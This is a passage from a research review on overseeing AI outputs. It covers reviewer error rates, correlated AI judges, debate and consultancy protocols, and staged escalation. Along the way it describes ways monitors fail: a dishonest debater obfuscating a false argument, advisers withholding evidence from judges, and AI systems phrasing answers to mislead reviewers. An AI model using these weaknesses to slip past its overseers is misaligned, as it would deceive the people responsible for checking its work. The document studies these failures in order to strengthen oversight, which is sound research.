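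People are most likely to miss the rarest kinds of target. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who often sees careless bugs may still be poor at spotting a kind of deception that almost never occurs.

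Adding more reviewers doesn't necessarily help, because the rarity of what they're looking for biases them all in the same direction. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous white blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51% of them, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more.

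### When a higher threshold is right

If misses and false alarms are equally bad, people are right to raise their threshold for flagging outputs when bad ones become rare. An ambiguous sign is more likely to be a false alarm when one output in a hundred is bad than when half are. Evans and colleagues make the same point about flying saucers, but add that raising the threshold may be a mistake in medical screening, where a missed cancer is worse than an unnecessary recall.

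The habit of raising the threshold for flagging when problems are rare is a mistake if misses are much worse than false alarms. Under the expected-cost rule, if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold at a base rate of 1% is the same as the best threshold at a base rate of 50% when both errors are equally bad. A reviewer who raises the threshold anyway is responding correctly to the base rate but ignoring how much worse misses are.

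The radiologists may not have made this mistake. Under the equal-width model, at a prevalence of 1%, their threshold in the clinic was the best one if missing a cancer is about 80 times as bad as flagging a healthy woman. At the clinic's usual prevalence of about 0.3%, the ratio is about 270. These figures are rough because Evans and colleagues chose test cases that varied in difficulty, so the error rates may not match those for ordinary patients. Still, a miss rate of 30% doesn't by itself prove that the threshold was too high. With a d′ of 1.37, the radiologists could have missed fewer cancers only by flagging more than 20% of the healthy cases.

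### Growing more confident in wrong answers

Someone who checks an AI's answer has usually seen it before they start, and may look for reasons to believe it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues tested this in *Confirmation Bias* (2026) with 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom. Each answered 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For every question, participants gave a probability for each option, then saw an answer from a 2023 version of GPT-4 and revised their probabilities. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without generative AI, before giving a final judgement.

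GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Participants knew only that it was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time". About half of them also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

The list didn't help. Participants who received it chose the right answer 73% of the time, and those who didn't chose it 74% of the time (p = 0.19). Accepting every answer from GPT-4 would have given a score of 75%. The experiment had 90% power to detect a gain of about four questions out of 48, so it could have missed a smaller benefit.

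Research improved people's judgements on average. In the group without the list, participants' odds on the correct option were about 3.2 times as high at the end as at the start, and about 2.2 times as high as just before the research. But on the questions that GPT-4 got wrong, both groups became more confident in its answer after reading it, and again after researching it. Recchia and colleagues show this rise in a graph but don't estimate its size separately. They estimate that, in the group without the list, the odds on GPT-4's answer rose by about twice as large a factor when the answer was right as when it was wrong.

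In signal detection terms, the participants' research seems to have helped them distinguish right answers from wrong ones, because their confidence rose more for the right ones. It also seems to have made them more willing to accept any answer, including a wrong one. In their written explanations, many took a failure to find contradicting information as support for GPT-4, which may explain why they became more accepting. One wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Failing to find a contradiction is weak evidence if the person wouldn't have found or recognised one anyway.

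The participants could still have been useful as overseers despite their accuracy figures. GPT-4 answered 36 of the 48 questions correctly, so a participant who scored 74% must have rejected about as many right answers as wrong ones. Someone who rejected 3 of the 12 wrong answers and 3 or 4 of the 36 right ones would have a soundness of 25% and a false-rejection rate of about 10%. If both errors are equally bad, that person's review is no better than accepting every answer, but if a false acceptance is ten times as bad as a false rejection, the review is better.

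Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a language model outperformed both the model alone and people alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more messages with the model were less likely to be right. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. This strategy can raise accuracy, but it provides no soundness on questions reviewers can't answer themselves, and they will face more of these questions as models become more capable.

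### Inserted test cases

One remedy for the low-prevalence effect is to insert known bad cases into the reviewer's work. Airports already do this with Threat Image Projection, which adds fictitious guns or explosives to X-ray images of real bags and tells screeners when they have spotted one. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) notes that airports have mainly used it to train screeners and monitor their performance, and tests whether such cases also improve detection of real targets.

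In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, and 10% of the ordinary trials contained a T. Each student did one block with 50 additional trials that gave feedback, and one block without the additional trials. For some students, every additional trial contained a T and the trials were scattered through the block. For the others, half contained a T and all 50 ran consecutively in the middle. Both arrangements increased the share of Ts that students found in the ordinary trials, without significantly increasing false alarms. In a later experiment with eye tracking, scattered additional trials increased detection from 68% to 76%.

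Becker and colleagues conclude that the students became better at finding targets, not just more willing to report them. Their eye-tracking data support this, because the test cases drew students' eyes towards shapes like the inserted targets but had no detectable effect on how readily students identified an item once they had looked at it. The false-alarm data are weaker evidence. If students had only lowered their threshold for reporting a target, the increase in detection from 68% to 76% would have come with a rise in false alarms from 1.1% to about 2%, a change small enough to be hard to measure.

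Earlier experiments had less favourable results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven changes to the task that Wolfe and colleagues tried. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each mammogram.

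The most serious limitation for AI oversight is that inserting targets doesn't help people find different kinds of target. When students looked for both Ts and Os but all the inserted targets were of one kind, they got no better at finding the other. An AI company that plants familiar bugs in its reviewers' queue may therefore make them better at finding those bugs but no better at detecting a new form of deception.

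The number of planted cases needed depends on how common the company wants bad outputs to appear. If 1% of real outputs are bad, making 10% of the queue bad requires one planted case for every ten real ones, and making half of it bad nearly doubles the queue. Even a few planted cases help audit reviewers, as Evans and colleagues suggest for mammography, by revealing misses that nobody would otherwise notice.

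### Feedback, rewards and instructions

Giving reviewers accurate feedback on every decision can make the low-prevalence effect worse. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in the criterion in studies that gave feedback after every trial than in studies that gave none. When targets are rare, most of the feedback confirms that no target was present, so people learn to expect none. In some classification tasks without feedback, the shift reverses, and people count more borderline cases as targets when real ones become rare.

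Giving reviewers feedback on a set of cases with more positives can lower their threshold for flagging a case. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where users compete to label medical images. In the images that needed labels, 20% of the cells were cancerous. Participants received feedback only on a separate set of images mixed in with these, in which either 20% or 50% of the cells were cancerous. Those who received feedback on the 50% set missed fewer cancerous cells in the unlabelled images but raised more false alarms. Such feedback is therefore useful if reviewers' thresholds are too high, given the relative harm of misses and false alarms, but harmful if their thresholds are already low enough.

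Researchers have also given people false feedback that exaggerates their misses. In a mammogram-screening task that Caruso and colleagues cite, the feedback lowered participants' thresholds so far that it reversed the usual effect. An employer that did this would be deceiving its reviewers and risk replacing too many misses with too many false alarms.

*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets better with unequal rewards than with equal ones, but that prevalence influenced their searches more than reward did.

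Becker and colleagues describe an experiment that asked people to pick the item most like the target instead of deciding whether a target was present. This eliminated the low-prevalence effect, but people then picked something in every image, including those without a target. When other researchers added a second step, in which participants decided whether the chosen item was a target, the effect came back.

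### Confidence ratings

Asking reviewers how likely an output is to be bad, instead of whether to reject it, allows someone else to set the threshold. Half of the DiagnosUs participants gave probabilities in this way. Epping and colleagues then recalibrated the probabilities using images with known answers, according to the formula

ln(q/(1 − q)) = a × ln(p/(1 − p)) + b

where p is the stated probability, q is the corrected one, and a and b are fitted to the known answers. As long as a is positive, the correction preserves the order of one person's ratings, so it can't improve that person's discrimination.

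Among participants whose feedback images were 20% cancerous, recalibrating each person separately and using a 50% cut-off raised the share of cancerous cells missed from 35–40% to about 60%. It also lowered the share of healthy cells wrongly flagged from 10–15% to about 3%. Both pairs of rates give a d′, a measure of how well people tell the two kinds of cell apart, of roughly 1.5 to 1.6, so recalibration mostly moved the threshold for calling a cell cancerous. A 50% cut-off is right only if missing a cancerous cell is exactly as bad as flagging a healthy one.

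Epping and colleagues got much better results by averaging nine people's recalibrated probabilities and then recalibrating the average. Before the second recalibration, the averages were too low. For example, about three-quarters of the images with an average between 29% and 43% were cancerous. Afterward, the group missed about 9% of cancerous cells and wrongly flagged about 3% of healthy ones, for a d′ of about 3.2. Averaging combined the evidence of nine people, and the second recalibration moved the threshold to where that evidence was useful.

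Confidence ratings are useful only if people are less confident about bad outputs than good ones. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* were often highly confident in work with silent defects, and no correction can separate two outputs that reviewers rate the same. The cases with known answers that are used to correct the ratings also have to resemble the real cases. A company could correct its reviewers' ratings using ordinary bugs and still not know how often reviewers who are 90% confident are right when an AI system is trying to mislead them.

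### AI assistance

AI assistance can give reviewers evidence they would not have found themselves, which should improve their discrimination. It can also give them a verdict to defer to. In an earlier experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people answered questions after chatting with GPT-3.5. They were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model alone, which was right 75% of the time. People who also saw the model's arguments for both options scored 73%, not significantly different from the model's score.

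GPT-4's suggested research questions failed in the main experiment partly because many were poor. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Better models would presumably write better suggestions, so this result is weak evidence of what current assistance could achieve.

Recchia and colleagues also cite a review of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that found that people and AI systems together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when the people were better than the AI, but it tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better, which is a concern for oversight of highly capable systems.

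Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system found 71 errors, and all the systems together found 93. Litvak did not measure false positives, so we can't tell how much of this success came from good discrimination and how much from a low threshold. For all seven errors that no system found, Litvak had deleted information from the paper.

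*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* found a similar weakness in AI judges of clinical notes. It tested five kinds of remedy, including changes to what the judge checked, how it answered and how many votes it had. All moved the judge's operating point along the same weak ROC curve, and none made it reliable at detecting omissions in a single note. The physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages missed omissions about as often as other errors. A human reviewer might therefore add most by looking for what is missing before reading the AI's list of faults, though none of these experiments tested that division of labour.

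## Repeated checks, several judges and debate

An overseer with a weak ROC curve needs more evidence, and the simplest way to get some is to check again. In the theory of interactive proofs, this always works. Suppose a verifier accepts true claims with probability 2/3 and false ones with probability 1/3. It runs the exchange n times, making fresh random choices each time, and goes with the majority. The verdict is wrong only if at least half of the runs go wrong, when only about a third should. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent trials is likely to stray from its expected value, gives:

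P(wrong verdict) ≤ e^(−2n(1/2 − 1/3)²) = e^(−n/18)

The bound applies to both true and false claims, so more runs reduce both kinds of error. It guarantees an error rate below 1% after 83 runs, though an exact calculation shows that fewer than 50 are enough.

The voting rule determines how much each error shrinks. The table shows the results when the overseer from the first table of counts, with 90% completeness and 80% soundness, checks each output three times with independent errors.

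| Rule | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 90% | 80% |
| Reject if any of three checks rejects | 72.9% | 99.2% |
| Reject if at least two reject | 97.2% | 89.6% |
| Reject only if all three reject | 99.9% | 51.2% |

Only the majority rule improves both rates. The other two use the same evidence with a more extreme threshold.

### Judges who share a mistake

The calculation requires errors in different runs to be independent. The verifier in the graph example ensures this by making a new secret choice in every round, so a cheating prover who guessed right last time is no more likely to guess right next time. Having an AI judge reread a proof does not ensure independence. A judge that lacks the knowledge to see a flaw will probably miss it on every reading, and other judges trained on similar data may miss it too.

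Suppose each judge accepts 20% of bad outputs. In one panel, the judges' errors are independent. In another, every judge accepts the same 5% of bad outputs, and errors on the rest are independent. If a majority of n judges accepts a fraction M(n) of the rest, the second panel accepts a fraction 0.05 + 0.95 × M(n) of all bad outputs.

| Number of judges | Accepted if errors are independent | Accepted if 5% fool every judge |
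|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 11.4% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 5.7% |
| 25 | 0.04% | 5.0% |

The second panel's error rate stops falling at 5%, however many judges join. Requiring unanimity doesn't remove these errors, because one bad output in 20 always gets every judge's approval. Unanimous approval can therefore be at most 20 times as probable for a good output as for a bad one. With a base rate of 1% and a cost ratio of 10,000, an overseer needs evidence of about 100 to 1 to accept an output, so this panel could never justify an acceptance.

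Voting can even do harm. If three judges each err on 20% of cases, and always in pairs, the majority is wrong on 30%.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how independent real AI judges are. Nine language models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as correct if it matched the label chosen by most of 100 human annotators. If the models' errors had been independent, a majority of the nine would have been right about 94% of the time. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. On a second set of sentences, the best judge beat the panel by 84.2% to 77.7%, though a user would have had to know in advance which judge was best.

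All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been fewer than one. They gave the same label to 319 pairs and were right about 290 of them (90.9%), whereas nine independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time. Kohli also tried standard ways of weighting the votes, but even with access to the correct answers, these closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and an independent one.

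A formula from survey statistics converts the shared errors into an effective number of votes. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, then:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The errors of Kohli's nine judges had an average correlation of 0.391, so together the judges were worth 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6. Some of the "errors" may be reasonable disagreements, because Kohli deliberately included sentences that divide human readers. But the panel was worth only 2.0 votes on a different task, choosing the better of two answers.

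*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (September 2026) found somewhat less overlap. It tested ten open-weight judges on 1,133 pairs of answers and found an average correlation of 0.206, which makes the ten judges worth 3.5 independent votes. Judges that differed only in training seed had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Mixing models is therefore better than running one model repeatedly, but it removes only part of the overlap.

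Human panels have the same problem to some degree. UK AISI's research agenda *Computational Complexity Theory* warns that human judges' biases are highly correlated between people and over time. Kohli's human annotators shared fewer errors than the models did, giving 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, but their own labels also defined what counted as an error.

### Adding up checks by a fallible person

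Zhang and colleagues avoid the assumption of independence by counting each passed check only for as much as it is guaranteed to be worth. Two numbers determine this. The first, q, is the greatest chance that a false claim passes the check when the reviewer carries it out correctly. The other, c, is the smallest chance that the reviewer does carry it out correctly. If a botched check always passes, a false claim passes with probability at most:

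q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

The reviewer starts with an evidence value of 1 and multiplies it by 1/q̄ after each passed check. If a check fails, the reviewer rejects immediately. The reviewer accepts when the value reaches 1/δ (20 when δ is 5%) and rejects if the allotted rounds run out first.

Zhang and colleagues prove that this reviewer accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, whatever the prover does. When the claim is false, each check multiplies the evidence by 1/q̄ with probability at most q̄ and otherwise reduces it to zero, so the evidence never grows on average. Likewise, a gambler who starts with 1 coin and plays games that are at best fair has at most a 5% chance of ever holding 20.

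A true claim has to survive every round. If a is the smallest chance that an honest model answers adequately, the reviewer accepts a true claim with probability at least

(a₁ × c₁) × (a₂ × c₂) × … × (a_K × c_K)

where K is the number of rounds needed to reach 1/δ without a mistake.

Both results apply even if the rounds aren't independent, as long as the limits q, c and a hold after every possible series of earlier exchanges. The limit c must hold even when a dishonest model words accurate answers so that the reviewer is more likely to misread them. A reviewer's average success rate doesn't establish a limit that holds after every exchange, and Zhang and colleagues had no measurements of such a limit for real people.

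More checks make a false claim less likely to pass but give a true claim more chances to fail. The limit on false acceptance therefore sets the minimum number of checks, and the limit on false rejection sets the maximum. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the review may have at most a 10% chance of accepting a false claim and a 20% chance of rejecting a true one. A false claim passes a correctly executed check 20% of the time, and the reviewer's reliability starts at 98.5% and falls by 0.1 percentage points per check. Any fixed number of checks from two to eleven meets both limits. With two checks, a false claim passes at most 4.5% of the time and a true claim passes at least 97% of the time. With eleven, a false claim passes at most about once in 20 million reviews, but a true claim is guaranteed to pass only 80% of the time.

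Sometimes only one length of check meets the targets for both false acceptance and false rejection. Suppose a reviewer has to decide whether an AI system has correctly multiplied two 20 × 20 matrices, A and B, with targets of 5% for false acceptance and 10% for false rejection. Redoing the whole multiplication would expose any error, but Zhang and colleagues assume that a person completes such a long calculation correctly only 93.8% of the time.

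The alternative is a random test that Rusins Freivalds published in 1977. The reviewer picks a random column of 0s and 1s, multiplies it by B and then by A, and compares the result with the claimed product times the same column. If the claimed product is wrong, the test detects the error for at least half of all such columns. Because the test is short, the reviewer is assumed to be about 99% reliable.

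| Review | False acceptance at most | True acceptance at least |
|---|---|---|
| One full multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five random tests | 3.3% | 91.1% |

Five is the only number of tests that meets both targets. Four tests would allow up to 6.5% false acceptance, and with six the reviewer could no longer guarantee 90% true acceptance.

If these limits were actual error rates, the full multiplication would have a d′ of 3.1 and the five tests 3.2. So the five tests are mainly stricter, and only slightly better at telling correct products from incorrect ones. The comparison also depends on how hard the long calculation is for a person. Halving the mental load that Zhang and colleagues assumed for it changes its limits to 3.4% and 96.6%. The full multiplication then meets both targets and guarantees a higher rate of true acceptance than the five tests.

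Random checks work badly when one flaw hides among many sound parts. Suppose again that a conference timetable has 100 requirements and the organiser carries out each check correctly 90% of the time. If there is a single clash, a random check has a guaranteed chance of only 0.9% of exposing it, so each pass multiplies the evidence by about 1.009. The organiser would need 332 passes for the evidence to reach 20, and almost no timetable, good or bad, would be sure of passing that many error-prone checks. Checking each of the 100 requirements once would be far better.

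### Debate as a search for the flaw

The organiser would need only one check if someone pointed to the clash. That is the idea behind debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems. Two models argue for opposite answers, and each has a reason to find the flaws in the other's argument.

In the simplest version of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' doubly-efficient debate, debater A writes out every step of an argument that a claim is true. Debater B names one step as wrong, and a human judges only that step. If the human's judgements are fixed and define what is correct, an honest A always wins when the claim is true and an honest B always wins when it is false, so both error rates are zero. The honest debater needs little more computation than solving the problem would take, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

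People often disagree, so a second version treats each human judgement as random. At each step, A states how likely a person is to say yes. B can stop the debate and challenge one of these figures, which the judge then tests by asking a sample of people. A true claim wins with probability at least 3/5 and a false one with probability at most 2/5. Repeating the debate lowers both error rates, as with any interactive proof. Hoeffding's inequality limits each error rate to e^(−n/50) after n debates, so 231 debates would bring both below 1%.

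These guarantees depend on several assumptions. The second version requires that small changes in human judgements change the final answer only slightly. If no judgement's probability changes by more than some small amount, the probability of the final answer can change by at most K times that amount. An average over many people's answers meets this requirement with a small K, but whether an odd number of people said yes does not, because one changed answer reverses the result. The number of human judgements needed grows with K² but not with the length of the argument. With the constants in the published protocol, that number is in the millions when K is 1.

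Soundness in a debate also depends on B, because the judge relies on B to find the faulty step, whereas in a classical interactive proof the verifier's own questions protect it from every dishonest prover. If A and B are copies of the same model, B may overlook whatever A overlooked, and the judge may never see the mistake.

The protocol also requires A to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that very capable systems may solve problems that have no such argument of manageable length. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) study protocols that need only one prover and no opponent, and can still consult human judgement.

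### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In recursive debate, the debaters don't have to write out the whole argument. One splits the claim into a few smaller claims, the other picks one to dispute, and they repeat this until the remaining claim is simple enough for a person to judge. But the first debater can split a false claim so that neither debater knows which part is false. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it arose in early experiments with human debaters.

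Suppose A claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A splits the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. B can run a fast test that shows the number isn't prime, but finding the range that contains a factor could take impractically long. B knows that the argument is wrong somewhere but can't say where, so A will probably win the debate.

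The judge could instead reject an argument whenever B insists that it contains an error somewhere. That would fix the soundness problem, since A could no longer win with a false claim, but it would create a completeness problem, since a dishonest B could defeat any long, honest argument by insisting that it contains an error.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), the prover, A, still splits the claim into parts, but B only estimates how likely each part is to be true. A then picks a part and earns a reward by showing that B's estimate is too high or too low. A human judgement settles the last round. If one of q parts is false and nobody can tell which, B can give each part a 1/q chance of being false. A then can't find an estimate that is far off, so it earns very little.

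Their theorem concerns the prover's average payoff, not the probability that the judge accepts a claim. Two conditions describe an argument that an honest prover can win with. The prover must know the answers to all the parts, and the argument must be stable, meaning that small errors about the parts have only a small effect on the conclusion. If each part's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion may change with probability at most ρ × ε. For an argument with d levels of splitting, the theorem guarantees the following:

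- **Completeness:** on almost all questions where both conditions hold, an honest prover has an expected payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does.
- **Soundness:** for any prover, there is an estimator that limits its average payoff to 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions it answers correctly, plus a small error η.

A prover that is often wrong therefore earns less than an honest one. The soundness result doesn't require a stable argument, and it holds even if the prover obfuscates. However, the proof only shows that a suitable estimator exists. The procedure that constructs it would take exponential time, so developers would have to hope that training finds a good one another way.

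If an honest argument is unstable, the prover loses on average, even if both debaters know that the claim is true. The protocol can't distinguish such arguments from false ones, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose to reject both, which preserves soundness but reduces completeness.

How often this happens depends on the subject. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. A proof with 100 steps that must all hold has a ρ of 100, because a 0.1% chance of error in each step can add up to a 10% chance that the proof fails. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical claims in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and debate only the claims that rest on looser evidence.

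Even an argument with plenty of evidence may depend on one fragile step. In its agenda, UK AISI gives the example of a debater who first has to explain what the question means. A mistake in that step can invalidate the rest of the argument, however many studies the debater cites. UK AISI suspects that most real arguments contain at least one such step.

An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined stability using conditional probabilities. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the mistake, and the corrected version is dated July 2026. The new definition limits each part's overall chance of error and allows the errors to coincide in any way. In the drug example, if each study has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the majority has at most a 4% chance, even if many of the studies are wrong because of the same bad dataset.

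### A judge who is wrong about some questions

All these theorems assume that human judgement is correct apart from random disagreement, so if most people would give the same wrong answer to a question, that answer counts as true. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Geoffrey Irving of UK AISI proposed the weaker assumption that the judge is wrong on at most a small share ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones.

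In Irving's protocol, Alice argues that a claim is true and Bob tries to refute it. Bob may mark some of the possible questions, up to a share ε, and dictate the judge's answer to any marked question that comes up. If a false claim would succeed only because the judge is wrong about some questions, Bob can mark those questions and correct the answers. But a dishonest Bob can also replace right answers with wrong ones. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice wins only with an argument that would survive errors on any share ε of the questions.

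A larger ε therefore protects against more mistakes by the judge but makes more true claims impossible to prove. A commenter on Irving's post gave a pessimistic example in which the claim is that a particular program eventually stops. The questions that bear on this program are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs, so Bob could mark every one of them, and Alice would lose unless she could prove the claim unaided. Another comment in the discussion suggested raising ε until the debates stop producing useful work, then lowering it slightly. Like a monitor's false-rejection budget, this rule sets how much good work is lost, and the level of protection follows from that.

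It is also unclear which questions ε should refer to. A judge may be wrong on only 1% of the questions people normally ask, but debaters trained to win might learn to steer every debate towards that 1%. The judge would then be wrong nearly all the time. Developers can observe which questions arise in debates, so they could measure ε on those. But they would still have to assume that the judge is right about most of these questions, which may be strange ones that nobody can answer reliably.

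### Debate against a single adviser

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one adviser argues for an answer and a less informed judge decides whether to believe it. The exchanges between language models on GPQA described earlier have this form. In most early experiments, the adviser had to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues recruited 19 people, most of them experienced debaters, to argue about short stories. The judges couldn't read the stories, but the debaters could show them short quotations. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, which had a single adviser. In 52% of the mistakes in consultancy, a dishonest adviser had kept the relevant evidence from the judge. In 46% of the mistakes in debate, the honest debater had missed an important argument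 or quotation. Better debaters should make such omissions rarer, while better advisers would probably cause more mistakes by withholding evidence. With GPT-4 as the debater and adviser, the two methods did equally well.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had language models argue about similar stories. Human judges were wrong in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates. At least 88% of the consultancy mistakes happened when the adviser was arguing for the wrong answer, and in most of these the judge failed to get the decisive evidence from the adviser. Since advisers argued for the wrong answer about half the time, judges must have believed roughly 39% of the wrong advisers and disbelieved only about 5% of the right ones. Consultancy therefore had a completeness of about 95% but a soundness of only about 61%.

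That difference matters because real advisers are not usually wrong half the time. If an adviser were wrong on 10% of questions and the judge's error rates stayed the same, the judge would reach a wrong verdict on about 8.6% of questions in consultancy and 12% in debate. But the judge would accept a wrong answer on 3.9% of questions in consultancy and 1.2% in debate. On these figures, debate is better only if a false acceptance is more than about 2.3 times as harmful as a false rejection. The calculation is rough, because a judge who knew that the adviser was usually right would be more inclined to believe it.

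AI judges in these early experiments were even more trusting. Michael (2024), in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, recalls that the AI judge used by Khan and colleagues believed the adviser about 90% of the time. A judge like that accepts most true answers and most false ones. Recchia and colleagues cite a related finding that stronger advisers made judges less accurate by persuading them more often. Michael also mentions experiments at Google DeepMind in which debate didn't help on questions with no hidden text. This suggests that part of debate's earlier success came from revealing evidence the judge couldn't otherwise see.

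Newer experiments let the adviser choose which answer to defend. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a model propose its own solution to a programming task or visual puzzle and argue for it. This makes consultancy a fairer comparison for debate, because no adviser has to defend an answer it would not have given itself. In the debates, a second model acted as a critic that could agree or disagree. The judge, a weaker model, could see the whole problem and the proposed solution.

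In three of five pairings of debater and judge, adding a critic cut the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the share of right solutions that it rejected stayed roughly the same. The critic therefore helped the judge tell right solutions from wrong ones, whereas a stricter threshold would have made the judge reject more right solutions. On the puzzles, by contrast, the adviser's one-sided explanations made judges accept more solutions, both right and wrong.

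Debate made no significant difference on the other two pairings, where the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges also checked less themselves once a critic had spoken. Elasky and colleagues reviewed correct verdicts by gpt-oss-20B and found that it had verified the solution itself in 67–82% of consultancies but only 16–31% of debates, where it mostly summarised what the critic had said. They therefore suggest testing two things before relying on debate: whether the critic beats the judge, and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. They acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

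Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. Removing the later rebuttals changed only 1–6% of verdicts on the three successful pairings. On the programming tasks, replacing the critic with a second adviser did not close the gap, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the improvement. The size of the gain also depended on the wording of the judge's instructions. For one pairing, a simpler prompt cut debate's advantage on a combined measure of both errors from 14.0 to 7.3 points.

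Debate also seems to help people judge questions they already have opinions about. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a consultancy. Debate made people more confident mainly when they were right, while consultancy tended to make them more confident whether they were right or wrong.

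*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) also found that human judges' accuracy rose, from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it. The results for AI judges were mixed. In one setup, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall could be due to chance (p = 0.068).

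## Staged monitoring and escalation

Most of the methods in the previous section put the same effort into every output, however harmless it looks. An overseer can accept an output, reject it, or escalate it, which means passing it to a check that takes more time and resources. The overseer can then reserve that check for the outputs where it is most likely to change the verdict.

### When a further check is worth its cost

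The standard rule for escalation comes from C. K. Chow, an engineer who worked in the 1950s on machines that read printed characters. When a character was too smudged to classify with confidence, a machine could output its best guess or reject the character, and Chow worked out when it should reject. Engineers call this a "reject option", which corresponds to escalation in AI oversight.

Suppose an overseer thinks an output is bad with probability p, and a further check costs E and always gives the right answer. As before, accepting the output has an expected cost of p × C_FA and rejecting it (1 − p) × C_FR. The overseer should escalate when E is smaller than both, which means when:

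E/C_FA < p < 1 − E/C_FR

Escalation is worthwhile only when the probability that an output is bad falls within a middle range. Below this range the output is too likely to be good to justify the check, and above it the output is too likely to be bad. If both kinds of error carry the same loss, the rule is to escalate whenever the more likely verdict has a probability below 1 − E/C, where E is the loss from escalating and C is the loss from an error.

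Real checks also make mistakes. If the further check has soundness S and a false-rejection rate F, the expected cost of escalating is:

E + p × (1 − S) × C_FA + (1 − p) × F × C_FR

The table shows which outputs to escalate when a false acceptance is 100 times as bad as a false rejection. Losses are in units of one false rejection.

| Cost of the further check | Escalate if the check is perfect | Escalate if it catches 90% of bad outputs and rejects 2% of good ones |
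|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | p between 0.01% and 99% | p between 0.03% and 8.8% |
| 0.1 | p between 0.1% and 90% | p between 0.13% and 8.0% |
| 0.5 | p between 0.5% and 50% | p between 0.58% and 4.4% |
| 1 | never | never |

Without the option to escalate, the overseer would reject every output with more than about a 1% chance of being bad. Escalating to a perfect check, at a loss of 0.1 per check, would rescue most of the good outputs that would otherwise be rejected. The fallible check rescues far fewer because it lets through one bad output in ten. If an output has a 10% chance of being bad, the expected loss is 0.9 from rejecting it and about 1.1 from escalating it, so the overseer should reject it. A second stage that also used the first stage's suspicion score could do better by requiring stronger evidence before clearing the most suspicious outputs.

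The rule needs a believable estimate of the probability p. Kudum and colleagues found that the AI code reviewers they tested changed their stated probabilities when told about the costs. A reviewer that does this would escalate the wrong outputs.

### A low threshold first, a higher one last

A later stage can clear a good output that the first stage flagged, and the only loss is the extra check. But later stages never check a bad output that the first stage passed. The first stage should therefore flag outputs on much weaker evidence than it would need to reject them by itself.

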